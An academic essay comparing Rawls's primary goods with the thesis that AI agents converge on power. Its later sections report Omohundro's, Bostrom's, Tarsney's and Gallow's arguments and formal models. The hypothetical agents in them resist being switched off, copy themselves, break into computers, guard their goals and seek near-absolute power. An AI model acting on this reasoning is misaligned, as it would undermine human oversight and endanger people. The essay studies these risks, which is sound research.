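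The first is that happiness depends partly on the proportion of our aims that we achieve, and inclusive plans tend to raise that proportion. Someone who achieves three aims out of four, and then adds and achieves a fifth, goes from 75 to 80 percent. But as Rawls concedes, this argument does not apply to someone who is already sure of achieving everything he wants. Someone with four modest aims and the means to achieve them all could not raise the proportion by adding a fifth.

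Rawls's second reply is psychological. According to what he calls the Aristotelian Principle, people enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more when the activity is more complex. People who can do both generally prefer chess to checkers, and algebra to arithmetic. Such people have a reason to want wider interests and the means to pursue them. Rawls thinks the principle is true of human beings and suggests that natural selection may explain it, but he presents it as a tendency that other motives can outweigh.

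Rawls also imagines someone for whom the Aristotelian Principle is false, an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on lawns, and who makes his living by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls concludes that counting grass is this man's good if his nature really is to enjoy nothing else and he cannot change it. He uses the example to argue that the definition of a person's good does not depend on the Aristotelian Principle. The example also gives some support to the list of primary goods, since even this man needs an income and the liberty to spend his days counting grass, though he would have little reason to want a large fortune.

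Rawls therefore relies on more than rationality to derive the list. He says it follows from the thin theory together with general facts about human wants and abilities, the care and training people need, the Aristotelian Principle, and our dependence on one another. The parties are entitled to use such facts because they are choosing principles for human beings.

### Self-respect

Rawls says that self-respect is perhaps the most important primary good. He added it after a reader, David Diamond, objected that Rawls's discussion of equality had neglected status. Self-respect consists of a person's secure conviction that his plan of life is worth carrying out and his confidence that he can carry it out, as far as that is within his power.

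Rawls counts self-respect among the things a rational person wants whatever else he wants, because without it "nothing may seem worth doing", or we lack the will to pursue the things we do value. A man might have money, leisure and every legal freedom, and still make no use of them because he thought his projects worthless or expected to fail.

But self-respect is unlike income and wealth in that nobody can save it, lend it or exchange it for something else, and someone already secure in it has no obvious use for more. Scanlon says that income and liberty are means to most of the things one may desire, whereas self-respect has a central place in any conception of the good. Rawls's own argument suggests something slightly different, that people need self-respect to pursue any ends at all, which makes it more like health than money.

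Rawls includes the bases of self-respect among the goods society distributes, because a government cannot give people a conviction of their own worth. He thinks that we keep our sense of worth mainly by having a plan that makes interesting use of our abilities, and by finding that people whose company we enjoy appreciate what we do. This does not require great talent, since each person needs only one association whose members share his interests and value his efforts. A village choir can do this for its singers even if a music critic would think they sing badly. Rawls believes that public life must also support self-respect, and that it does so when citizens respect one another's ends and settle their political claims by his two principles. The parties would give up almost anything to avoid social conditions that undermine self-respect, which he considers a strong reason for them to choose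 those principles.

A person can have self-respect in Rawls's sense without being ahead of anyone, which is not true of glory as Hobbes defined it in 1640. Rawls remarks that a person confident of his own worth is not grudging in appreciating others, so one citizen's self-respect can add to another's.

### Three plans of life

A small example shows why a person who does not know his ends would prefer all-purpose goods. Suppose a party knows he will become a violinist, a farmer or an astronomer, with equal probability. He must choose now between an income and a fine violin that he could never sell. The numbers are ratings, from 0 to 1, of how well each option would serve each plan.

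| | Violinist | Farmer | Astronomer | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Violin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

Someone who does not know which plan is his should take the income, whether he compares average outcomes or worst outcomes. The violinist would do better with the violin, but to prefer it on average, a person would have to think it more than 60 percent likely that he was the violinist.

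The two tests can also disagree. If the income served each plan at only 0.2, the violin would have the better average, 0.33 against 0.2, but the income would still have the better worst case, as it would at any figure above zero.

Rawls thinks the parties should choose the option whose worst outcome is best, a rule called maximin. He grants that the rule is usually a poor guide, but says it makes sense when we have little idea of the probabilities, when we care little about gains above what we can be sure of, and when the other options might turn out intolerably. He argues that all three conditions hold in the original position. Behind the veil, the parties have only the vaguest knowledge of likelihoods, so they could not know that the three plans were equally likely. The two principles guarantee an acceptable minimum, and some rival principles might permit serious losses of liberty, perhaps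 even slavery.

Rawls also considers how maximin can go wrong. Suppose one option yields either nothing or *n*, while the other yields either 1/*n* or 1. Maximin always selects the second, because 1/*n* is more than nothing. This may be reasonable when *n* is 2, but when *n* is a million it means giving up the chance of a million to guarantee at least a millionth. Rawls replies that real societies do not face such choices, because in a society with equal liberties and open positions the prospects of rich and poor cannot vary independently in this way. He acknowledges that this reply depends on how economies behave.

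The case for the income in the table does not depend on maximin, because the income does better on both tests. The parties could not have written the table themselves, since Rawls says that they cannot estimate how much satisfaction they would get from anything. They would know only that an income is of some use in all three lives and a violin in one, which is the kind of knowledge the list of primary goods gives them.

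### A measure of fair claims

Rawls says that the parties want as large a share as they can get, but he chose their knowledge and motives to make their agreement fair, not to predict what real people will do. He thinks some of them may find, once the veil is lifted, that they do not want a larger share, for religious or other reasons. This does not damage his argument, because nobody has to accept more than they want, and it was sensible to ask for more before they knew what they wanted.

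In an actual society, citizens can compare their shares of primary goods when one of them complains of unfair treatment. An office cleaner who thinks she gets too little can point to her wages, her rights at work and her chances of a better job. Other citizens can check these things without first agreeing on whether her way of life is good. Her complaint does not depend on how hard she has tried to get more, or on whether she will ever try.

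Rawls does discuss people who seek more authority over others than justice allows. He calls some of them bad, because they enjoy mastery and want acclaim, and others evil, because they delight in humiliating people. The man he calls merely unjust wants dominion for the sake of wealth and security, which are legitimate aims within limits. This man reasons much as Hobbes's kings do. Hobbes thought anyone might have good reason to act this way without a common power to protect him. Rawls is writing about people who have such protection, and he regards the same conduct as a willingness to do wrong to get what one wants.

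## The claim that AI agents will converge on power and resources

To reach his list of primary goods, Rawls needed facts about human beings, such as our enjoyment of complex activities and our dependence on one another. Omohundro and Bostrom try to do without such facts, because they are writing about machines whose designers could give them almost any goal. They start from what it generally takes to achieve a goal, and assume that the machine is good at working this out.

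### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers have built the system. Unless its designers are very careful, he expects even a chess-playing robot to stop people from switching it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources. He compares the robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

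Omohundro begins with self-improvement, because a change to the robot's own software affects everything it does afterwards. Suppose the robot can play ten games a day for a thousand days, or 10,000 games. If it first spends a hundred days rewriting its software so that it plays twice as fast, it will play 18,000. A programmer might forbid it to alter its own code, but Omohundro doubts that this would work for long, because a system that stood to gain from the change would look for a way around the ban, perhaps by building a second program to do the computations it could not do itself.

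Omohundro also expects such a system to make its preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles until the fuel ran out, and a rival could charge a fee at every stage. Markets and evolution remove only the weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting. A machine that can inspect its own design could look for all its weaknesses, and would have a reason to repair any that were easy to fix. In the limit it would act as if it maximized expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

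This part of the argument is weaker than the rest. Bostrom points out that an agent loses little by having some incoherent beliefs if it never expects to meet a bookmaker who could exploit them, and it saves some effort. Tarsney is skeptical that competition or training must produce agents that maximize expected utility, and treats the claim that they must as a substantial assumption. But an agent does not need perfectly consistent preferences to recognize that being dismantled would stop it from playing chess.

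The last step concerns resources, which Omohundro names as space, time, free energy and matter. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), an essay on his website, he argues that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that an agent can usually get better results with more of them. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible. It could always find a use for another computer, and it has no reason to care whom it hurts in getting more resources.

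### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom separates two claims that the chess example combines. The first is that a very intelligent machine could have a goal as narrow as chess. The second is that such a machine would seek much the same means as machines with other goals.

The first is the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means. A machine could have a lot of this skill and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how hard it would be to give a machine a particular goal. Bostrom thinks a machine that counts sand would be easier to build than one with human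 values.

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is really worth doing and do it. Bostrom answers with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain in the ordinary way unless it will come on a Tuesday. Parfit called this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, there may be moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, but a machine might plan superbly without understanding them. This reply works only because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, but intelligence in that narrow sense is what lets a machine get things done, so it is the relevant kind for predicting what the machine will do.

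Bostrom suggests three ways to predict what an intelligent machine will do, even if such a machine could want almost anything. We might know what goal its designers gave it, or that they copied its mind from a particular human brain. If we know neither, we can look for things that would raise its chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". The convergence thesis is that such things exist. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, and he gives a separate reason for each of his five candidates.

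**Self-preservation.** An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve that goal if it survives. Tarsney repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

**Keeping its final goals.** The agent is more likely to work for its present goals later on if it still has them.

**Better reasoning.** An agent that reasons better and knows more will tend to make better decisions. In the standard model, the value of a piece of information is the expected result of the best decision made with it, minus the expected result of the best decision made without it. This is never negative, because an agent can ignore what it has learned, and it is zero if the information would not change any decision. But learning takes time and effort, and an agent with a reliable adviser may not need to know much. Bostrom mentions the larva of the sea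 squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. He expects an agent to value intelligence very highly in one special case, where its goals are fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence, with a decisive advantage over everyone else.

**Better technology** lets an agent get more of what it values from the same materials and energy. Here too Bostrom notes drawbacks. Mechanized looms made cloth more cheaply but also made handloom weavers' skills obsolete, so the weavers who opposed them may have had good reasons.

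**Resources.** People usually gather far more than they need to stay alive, and Bostrom thinks much of this is for social reasons, such as gaining status, friends and influence. But he calls it "entirely unwarranted" to conclude that a machine outside any society would seek only enough computing power to run its mind, because with mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal. A machine could use them to think faster and for longer, make backup copies of itself and build defenses. Once it could build a spacecraft that copies itself, a single launch might be enough to begin settling much of the observable universe, so even a small benefit could justify it.

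The argument about resources is strongest for what Bostrom calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals. He says that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that would need a lot of resources to achieve it, or for agents competing with others of similar power. Hobbes's reasoning is almost the opposite. He argues in *Leviathan* that people need more power because others may take what they have.

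Bostrom does not claim to know how an agent would do any of this. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares 2016) compares the situation to playing chess against a far stronger program, when you can be very confident that the program will win even though you cannot predict its next move.

### From drives to power

Tarsney notes that later writers made power central to the argument, including Alexander Turner and his colleagues in 2021 and Joseph Carlsmith in 2022. Carlsmith wrote that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". This makes the claim hard to deny, but the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has complained that on some definitions it is true but uninteresting.

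Tarsney separates the claim about power from the conclusion that AI could be catastrophic, which needs two more premises. The first is that developers will struggle to be confident, before they release a system, that they have trained out any tendency to seek power. The second is that a system with superhuman abilities that values power as a means would endanger humanity, either by succeeding in taking control or through what it would do to get or keep it. Someone could accept everything Bostrom says about useful means and still reject either premise.

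Neither Hobbes nor Rawls appears in Omohundro's talk or Bostrom's paper, though grouping survival, knowledge and resources together as power makes the argument sound like Hobbes. The most Hobbesian passage is Bostrom's account of why people accumulate wealth. It mentions status, friends and influence, which resemble the riches, reputation and friends that Hobbes counts as instrumental powers. But Bostrom offers this as an ordinary observation about people, and then argues that a machine would want resources even without such motives.

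An earlier version of the idea also existed within computer science. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite a speculation by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might use up the Earth to build supercomputers. The texts therefore show a parallel with Hobbes and Rawls but no sign of influence.

### The first formal models

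Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to express mathematically what Omohundro and Bostrom had argued in words. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and adds up these values. It is indifferent to a region if that region's final state does not affect the total.

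Suppose an agent runs computers in a valley and cares only about the theorems they prove, not about the desert next door. It has ten unused units of energy. Building solar panels in the desert would use ten units and later return fifteen. This cannot leave the agent worse off, and will leave it better off if its best plan for the valley needs the extra five units. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a move like this a "cheap lunch". People living in the desert would change the calculation only if the agent's goal includes them or they can make the panels take more energy to build. Benson-Tilsen and Soares were answering writers who had suggested that powerful machines would leave humanity alone, for instance because the universe has plenty of resources elsewhere.

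They admit that their theorems are not difficult and will look trivial to anyone already convinced by Omohundro. But the model makes it easier to see what a critic would have to deny. In the model, extra resources never harm the agent, because it can leave them unused. Rawls similarly says that nobody has to accept a larger share than he wants. Hobbes's rich miser is a counterexample, since his money attracts envy whether or not he spends it.

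Turner and his colleagues used a different model, from reinforcement learning. An agent moves among a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Its power in a state is roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. They proved that in certain environments, the best policy for most reward functions keeps options open. They made sense of "most" by swapping rewards between states. If one reward function makes it best to give up options, swapping some of its rewards produces another that makes it best to keep them.

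Tarsney regards this as the closest precedent for his own work, but he notes that it shares two limits with other theorems of the period. It applies only to agents whose goal takes the form of a discounted sum of rewards, and it relies on substantial assumptions about the environment. A claim about a wide range of goals and situations needs a more general result.

### Four outcomes

Adding a fourth outcome to the example of the two doors gives a simple version of these results. An agent can take one branch to outcome W or another to a later choice among X, Y and Z. If the observer again treats every ranking as equally likely, there is a 3/4 probability that the agent ranks X, Y or Z highest. The observer should therefore expect the agent to choose the branch that keeps three outcomes open.

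The agent in this example need not care about keeping its options open. It may know that it wants Y and go where Y is, even though the observer does not know what it wants. Rawls's parties, by contrast, want all-purpose means because they do not know their own ends, and people in *Leviathan* want power partly to satisfy future desires.

The odds change if the larger branch may fail. Suppose the agent values failure at 0 and each of the four outcomes at a number drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. Only half of such agents will take the larger branch if its chance of failure is one in three, and only a quarter will if it is two in three. Tarsney says that calculations about agents with a limited chance of success would be the most interesting, but that the challenge is to find good reasons for assuming one distribution of goals over another.

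The figure of 3/4 also depends on how the observer counts the options. If W is a boat, and X, Y and Z are the same house painted in three colors, an agent that does not care about color has only two options. The observer should then expect it to take the boat as often as the house.

### What Tarsney proves

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others chance determines the branch, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A plan for the whole tree gives each outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls a set of such probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power, in Tarsney's sense, when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

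He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain its utilities will not change. He then draws its utility function at random from a distribution that must meet only three conditions. It must be symmetric across outcomes, so that swapping their utilities never changes the probability of an assignment. It must not rule out any region of possible utility functions. It must also give no probability to agents that value every outcome equally, since they have effectively no goals.

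"A wider range" can mean several things, and Tarsney proves a different result for each:

| Situation A gives more power than B if | An agent with random goals, choosing between them, |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and others | is more likely to choose A |
| A's range extends beyond B's in every direction | is almost certain to choose A |
| A offers every lottery that B does, and others, once we swap some outcomes | is at least as likely to choose A |
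| A's range extends beyond B's in every direction, once we swap some outcomes | is more likely to choose A |

A key that opens one more room illustrates the first row. Some agents will want what is in the room, and the others can leave the door shut. Money is closer to the second row. Suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a probability of 50 percent, leaving 25 percent for each of the others. With money, it could raise its chosen outcome to 80 percent, leaving 10 percent for each of the others. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others would gain. An agent that valued the three at 1, 0.5 and 0 would go from an expected utility of 0.625 to 0.85, and to get the money it would accept up to about a 26 percent risk of ending with the worst outcome.

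These results give some support to Bostrom's candidates. Survival offers an agent at least as many lotteries as destruction, and nearly always more. A destroyed agent can do nothing, and a surviving agent could usually get the same result by choosing to do nothing. Free information never reduces the range of lotteries, because the agent can act as if it had not learned anything. Tarsney is more cautious about resources, since few things improve an agent's chances of achieving every possible end. He also grants that real options seldom meet the conditions in the first two rows, because nearly every choice rules out something that another would have allowed.

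The last two rows are meant to handle such tradeoffs. Under them, an agent can have more power in one situation than in another even when the two offer different outcomes, as in the choice between W and the other three. Hobbes defined power as the means to what a person takes to be good, so what counts as power can vary with what the person wants. Tarsney needs a measure that does not depend on the agent's desires, because an observer who must know those desires to measure the agent's power cannot use that power to predict what the agent will do.

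### Options that no measure of power can rank

Tarsney next asks whether there is a complete ranking, in which any two situations can be compared and the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one. He proves that no such ranking exists unless we know more about how agents get their goals. His proof works for three or more outcomes. With four, it goes as follows.

An agent has two options. It can veto one outcome, which leaves each of the other three with a probability of one in three. Or it can boost one outcome to a probability of one in two, which leaves each of the others with one in six. Whether the veto or the boost is more useful depends on what kind of goals the agent has:

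| | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent that is happy with every outcome but one wants to prevent that outcome, while an agent that is happy with only one outcome wants to make it more likely. Both kinds of goals satisfy the condition that no outcome is favored in advance, and a distribution that meets all of Tarsney's conditions can come as close as we like to consisting entirely of either kind. An observer who knows only those conditions therefore cannot tell which option the agent is more likely to choose.

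Barry Hindess objected that Hobbes wrongly treated power as a single thing that people have more or less of. Tarsney's proof supports a limited version of that objection. Some positions are more powerful than others, but for many pairs of positions, no ranking by power would help us predict what an agent with unknown goals will do.

Rawls faced a related difficulty when he needed a ranking of bundles of primary goods that would be rational for people with any ends. He got around it partly by assuming that the parties care little for gains above a guaranteed minimum and a great deal about avoiding intolerable outcomes. This makes them resemble the agent that is easy to please, so they would take the veto. Bostrom cannot simply make the same assumption, because his thesis is supposed to cover agents of both kinds.

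### Agents within reach of absolute power

The two agents would no longer disagree if one option were absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can have whatever it wants most, so no agent that maximizes expected utility would prefer another situation, and many would sacrifice a lot or take a large risk to gain that power.

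Nobody is likely to have absolute power in this sense, but Tarsney shows that power close to it is nearly as attractive. If the agent could raise any one of the four outcomes to 97 percent, leaving each of the others with 1 percent, the hard-to-please agent would expect 0.97, far more than it could get from either the veto or the boost. The easy-to-please agent would expect 0.99, which is better than the boost but worse than the veto, which already gives it 1. Tarsney allows for such cases when he says that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking it.

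How much the thesis predicts therefore depends on what AI agents will be able to do. If some have a good chance of gaining control over nearly everything, it matters less that we don't know their goals, because that much control would serve almost any goal. The thesis predicts much less if they live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people control only a little of what happens. Pursuing power in such a world is risky and rules out some things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life.

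Tarsney adds that precise odds may not matter much for safety, since even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be alarming. But this chance would apply to a real machine only if its goals were something like a random draw, and he gives no argument that they will be. Developers choose how to train their systems, and that training might predictably give them values that make them reluctant to seek power.

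## How wide a range of agents and ends each claim covers

Rawls wrote that a rational person wants primary goods whatever else he wants. This claim covers a great many people, and some of his first critics tested it by looking for rational people whom these goods would not help, or would help less than they help others. Bostrom's claim about "a wide range of final goals" covers far more, and we can test it in a similar way.

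### Whether Rawls's list favors individualists

Michael Teitelman published "The Limits of Individualism" in 1972, a year after *A Theory of Justice*, and Adina Schwartz and Thomas Nagel made related criticisms in 1973. Broadly, they argued that wealth and liberty do more for people who pursue their own separate plans than for people who want to live communally, renounce possessions or carry on a traditional way of life.

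Adrian Piper summarizes two of these arguments in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*. Schwartz pointed out that the parties prefer more primary goods to less, and argued that this would lead to a society based on a preference for more wealth. A woman who discovered she was a socialist once the veil was lifted could not accept such a society. Nagel argued that the idea of primary goods counts against ways of life that depend on people's relations with one another. The parties might therefore commit themselves to arrangements that contradict their deepest convictions.

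Rawls had already given part of an answer when he said that nobody has to accept a larger share than he wants. That is enough for a hermit, who can give the money away, but it helps less if someone's way of life depends on other people. Suppose a hundred households farm a valley in common, and it takes at least sixty of them to maintain the dikes. A new law lets each household sell its land to outsiders. If fifty sell, the other fifty can't maintain the dikes and lose the life they wanted, even though the law gave every household a new option and forced none to sell. A ban on selling would protect those fifty but harm the households that want to leave.

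Communal ways of life still need primary goods; a monastery, for example, needs land, an income and freedom of religion. The critics have a better case against the assumption that the goods are about equally useful to everyone. In the earlier example of the violinist, the farmer and the astronomer, an income served each plan equally well. Suppose instead that private incomes score 0.9 for how well they serve an individualist's plan and 0.3 for a communal farmer's, while common ownership scores 0.4 and 0.7. Private incomes have the better average, 0.6 against 0.55, but common ownership has the better worst case, 0.4 against 0.3, so Rawls's own rule, maximin, would favor it.

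Rawls could reply that the parties have no such figures, because they cannot estimate how well anything would satisfy them, but their ignorance does not make the goods equally useful. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that the veil requires primary goods to be neutral but cannot ensure that they are.

Piper notes that objections of this kind assume what she calls the continuity thesis, that the parties are mature people with memories, hopes and regrets who will later live in the society they have chosen. If the original position is only a way of reasoning, nobody leaves it and discovers that she is a socialist. I doubt that this answers the objection, because Rawls wants actual socialists, who already know what they believe, to accept the result of the reasoning.

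### Rawls's revisions

Rawls replied in "Fairness to Goodness" (1975), which briefly sketched what we presuppose when we compare people by their primary goods. He revised the sketch in "Social Unity and Primary Goods", an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982). The main presupposition is that people can take responsibility for their ends. Rawls imagines one man who is content with milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. If their incomes are equal, the second man is less satisfied, but Rawls does not think this entitles him to more, because people have some part in forming their tastes. Those with modest tastes have presumably adjusted them to the income they could expect, and it would be unfair to give them less to make up for someone else's lack of foresight.

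This is reasonable to say about wine, but harder to say to a believer who thinks God requires her to live in a community of the faithful, because she does not regard her faith as something to adjust to her income. Rawls returns to the charge of individualism in a passage in Contemporary Thinkers' *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, where he takes up the worry that a view like his is "arbitrarily biased in favor of individualism".

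In the Dewey Lectures of 1980, Rawls made a larger change by giving the parties interests that rank above all their other ends. The 1982 essay describes these as interests in developing and using two "moral powers". One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which means being able to honor fair terms of cooperation. The other is the capacity to form a conception of the good, revise it and pursue it rationally. Rawls then explains what each primary good is for:

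| Primary good | Why citizens need it |
|---|---|
| Basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and conscience | To develop and use both moral powers |
| Free movement and choice of occupation | To pursue their final ends, and to change them |
| Powers of office | To give scope to their capacities for self-government and social life |
| Income and wealth | To achieve a wide range of ends, since these can be exchanged for other things |
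| Social bases of self-respect | To have a lively sense of their own worth and pursue their ends with confidence |

Only the essay's reason for counting income and wealth as primary goods closely resembles the original argument about all-purpose means. The essay also gives the powers of office a clearer purpose than they had in 1971.

Rawls now denies that we could find the primary goods by surveying people's final ends and asking what would help with most of them. He says there may be few ends that most people share, and those few might be no use to a theory of justice. He still relies on general facts about human wants, upbringing and dependence on one another, but only to work out what people with the two moral powers need, so the list of primary goods no longer rests on psychology alone.

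The essay also narrows the range of ends. Rawls says that a society can secure a sufficiently wide range of worthwhile lives, but that helping everyone advance their ends, whatever those are, is neither possible nor desirable, since some people may want to oppress others. He also limits the range of people to citizens who have physical and mental capacities within a normal range and cooperate over a complete life. He sets aside people with special medical needs, and suggests that Amartya Sen's idea of comparing people's basic capabilities might help with their cases. He adds that if his approach could not handle even ordinary illness and accidents, the idea of primary goods might have to be abandoned.

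### Piper's objection

In *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper objects that the revision gives the parties a moral motive before they have chosen any moral principles. As she describes the Dewey Lectures, each party's strongest desire is to become just. To want this, a party must already have some idea of what justice is, and that idea is likely to influence her choice of principles. Piper calls this interest in justice "an antecedent moral tie". It requires each party to make sure that everyone gets a fair share, whereas the parties of 1971 took no interest in one another's interests.

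She also thinks Rawls lost much of his audience. Most people know what it is like to compete for scarce resources. Even a cynic or an opportunist would have some reason to take Rawls's principles seriously if competitors who knew nothing about their own ends would choose them, but not if the people choosing them already wanted above all to be just.

Piper is right about this loss, but she goes too far when she says that the parties' motive "tautologically" requires them to choose the two principles. People can want to keep to fair terms without knowing which terms are fair, for example whether large differences in income are. The interest in forming and revising a conception of the good also accounts for much of the list, and it is not a desire to be just. In the 1982 essay, the parties represent citizens and try to do the best they can for them. The moral interests belong to the citizens,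 though the representatives still have to rank the goods by those interests.

Rawls presented the change as a clarification. In a footnote to the 1982 essay, he says that *A Theory of Justice* had not settled whether the account of primary goods was a matter for social theory alone or depended on a conception of the person. He thanks Teitelman, among others, for criticism on this point. The 1971 book gives some support to his description, since it already relied on facts about human beings and allowed that some people would not want a larger share of primary goods.

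Still, Rawls kept the list but gave up basing it on what any rational person would want. A ruthless merchant who cared nothing for justice was as good an example for the 1971 argument as anyone else, because he too would want money whatever he planned to do with it. On the 1982 account he still wants money, but his wanting it no longer helps to explain why money is on the list. Similarly, the man who counts blades of grass gets freedom of occupation because Rawls regards him as a citizen who could change his mind, even if he never does.

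He had a good reason to do so. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Liberalism* (1993) was his attempt to accommodate permanent disagreement among religious and philosophical doctrines. People who disagree so deeply may not find the same goods equally useful, but they may still agree on what free and equal citizens need. To agree on that, they must accept Rawls's ideal of citizenship, and a believer who does not think her faith is open to revision might well hesitate to accept it.

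### From people to machines

Hobbes's claim about "all mankind" includes the ruthless merchant. It requires only that people expect to have further desires and live among others who could take what they have, not that they care about justice or can revise their ends. Since these conditions are facts about human life, "all mankind" is a natural limit for his claim. He still allows exceptions, such as people who prefer ease to power.

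A machine may not be in that position, so Bostrom has to rely on how goals and means are related. If he limited his claim to a particular kind of agent, as Rawls did, he could no longer conclude that we should worry about machines whose goals we don't know.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests this claim while conceding a lot to Bostrom. He imagines a superintelligent agent that could have any goals, and gives it a utility function over every way things might turn out, each of which he calls a "world". He then asks whether rationality alone would make the agent more likely to choose some acts than others.

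He begins by proving that any act can have a higher expected utility than any alternative with different expected consequences. If acts A and B differ in this way, some set of worlds must be more probable after A than after B. Suppose the agent values every world in the set at some number *x* and every other world at a lower number *y*. A then has the higher expected utility. For example, if the set has a probability of 0.7 after A and 0.4 after B, and *x* is 10 and *y* is 0, then A is worth 7 and B is worth 4. There are infinitely many ways to choose *x* and *y*, so A has the higher expected utility for infinitely many possible desires. Swapping A and B in the argument shows that the same is true of B.

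Gallow points out that this does not undermine Bostrom's claim, which is only that agents are likely to pursue certain means. Infinitely many whole numbers are divisible by a thousand and infinitely many are not, but we would not expect to come across the two kinds equally often.

To get probabilities, Gallow draws the agent's desires at random, under three conditions. First, the agent's expected rating is the same for every world. Second, its actual rating of any world is as likely to be a given amount above that expected rating as the same amount below it. Third, its ratings of different worlds are independent of each other. Tarsney does not need the third condition.

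For any two acts A and B, the agent is therefore as likely to prefer A to B as B to A. Every set of desires has a mirror image, in which each rating above the expected value becomes one equally far below it, and vice versa. The mirror image is just as probable as the original and would give the agent the opposite preference.

### The biases Gallow finds

With more than two options, an agent may still be more likely to choose some than others. Gallow finds a bias toward acts that leave less to chance. Suppose that two acts each lead to a known world, and a third leads to one of two other worlds, depending on a coin toss. If the agent's ratings of the worlds are independent and follow the same normal distribution (a bell curve), it will choose each of the certain acts about 35 percent of the time and the coin toss about 30 percent. The value of the coin toss is an average of two ratings, so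 it tends to be middling, and the coin toss is less often the best or the worst of the three acts.

Gallow also finds that in many decisions the agent is more likely than not to keep its present desires. In one such decision, the agent can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will lead it to choose *a*. Gallow lets the agent care about the change itself, so getting *a* with the old desires and getting *a* with the new ones count as different worlds. If the agent's ratings of the three worlds are independent and follow the same distribution, it has a two in three chance of keeping its desires, because it can reach two of the three worlds by keeping them.

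The last bias is toward acts that leave more choices for later. Suppose a machine offers an agent five prizes, one a day, and the agent must either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. A randomly chosen agent has a one in five chance of liking the first prize best, so four times out of five it will wait. Some philosophers think a rational agent should choose a whole plan and stick to it, while others think it should predict what it will want to do at each later stage and choose with that in mind. Gallow finds the bias on both views, though for different reasons.

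He finds no general bias toward surviving, improving reasoning or technology, or acquiring resources. An agent that improves its reasoning can't be sure what it will then decide to do, so if anything it leaves more to chance. A highly disruptive agent may also leave more to chance by surviving than by being destroyed.

The option that leads to more choices can also be the one more likely to kill the agent. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If it survives the roulette, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires is more likely to prefer the roulette, because it leads to more choices. But the example depends on a safe option that leaves the agent nothing more to decide. Outside such games, an agent that survives usually has more choices ahead of it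 than one that does not.

Gallow stresses that these biases may be small. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. Similarly, a bias toward killing people would not make an agent likely to kill them.

### Resources and random desires

In a published reply to Gallow, a critic objects that his models contain no acts that resemble acquiring resources. The critic describes an agent that has a million steps to adjust a world of a thousand numbers. The agent can make small changes throughout, or use the first step to improve its technology and then make larger changes. By Gallow's theorem, any particular plan with the technology is as likely to be preferred as any particular plan without it. The critic asks instead whether the best of all the plans is likely to begin with the technology. In a race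 among nine equally good runners, each is as likely to beat any other as to lose to him, but if eight of the nine wear red, the winner will probably be wearing red.

Gallow answered that he was not sure what would happen in that case. More plans begin with the technology than with any other single step, which favors it, but those plans may leave more to chance, which counts against it.

I can give a definite answer for a simpler case, which I worked out from Tarsney's example of money. In that example, money let an agent raise the probability of whichever of three outcomes it chose from 50 to 80 percent. Suppose the agent can take the money without giving anything up. If it cares only which outcome comes about, it will always take the money. Gallow would let it care about the money as well, so each outcome with the money is a different world from the same outcome without it, which makes six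 worlds to rate. If the ratings are independent and follow the same normal distribution, about two agents in three will take the money.

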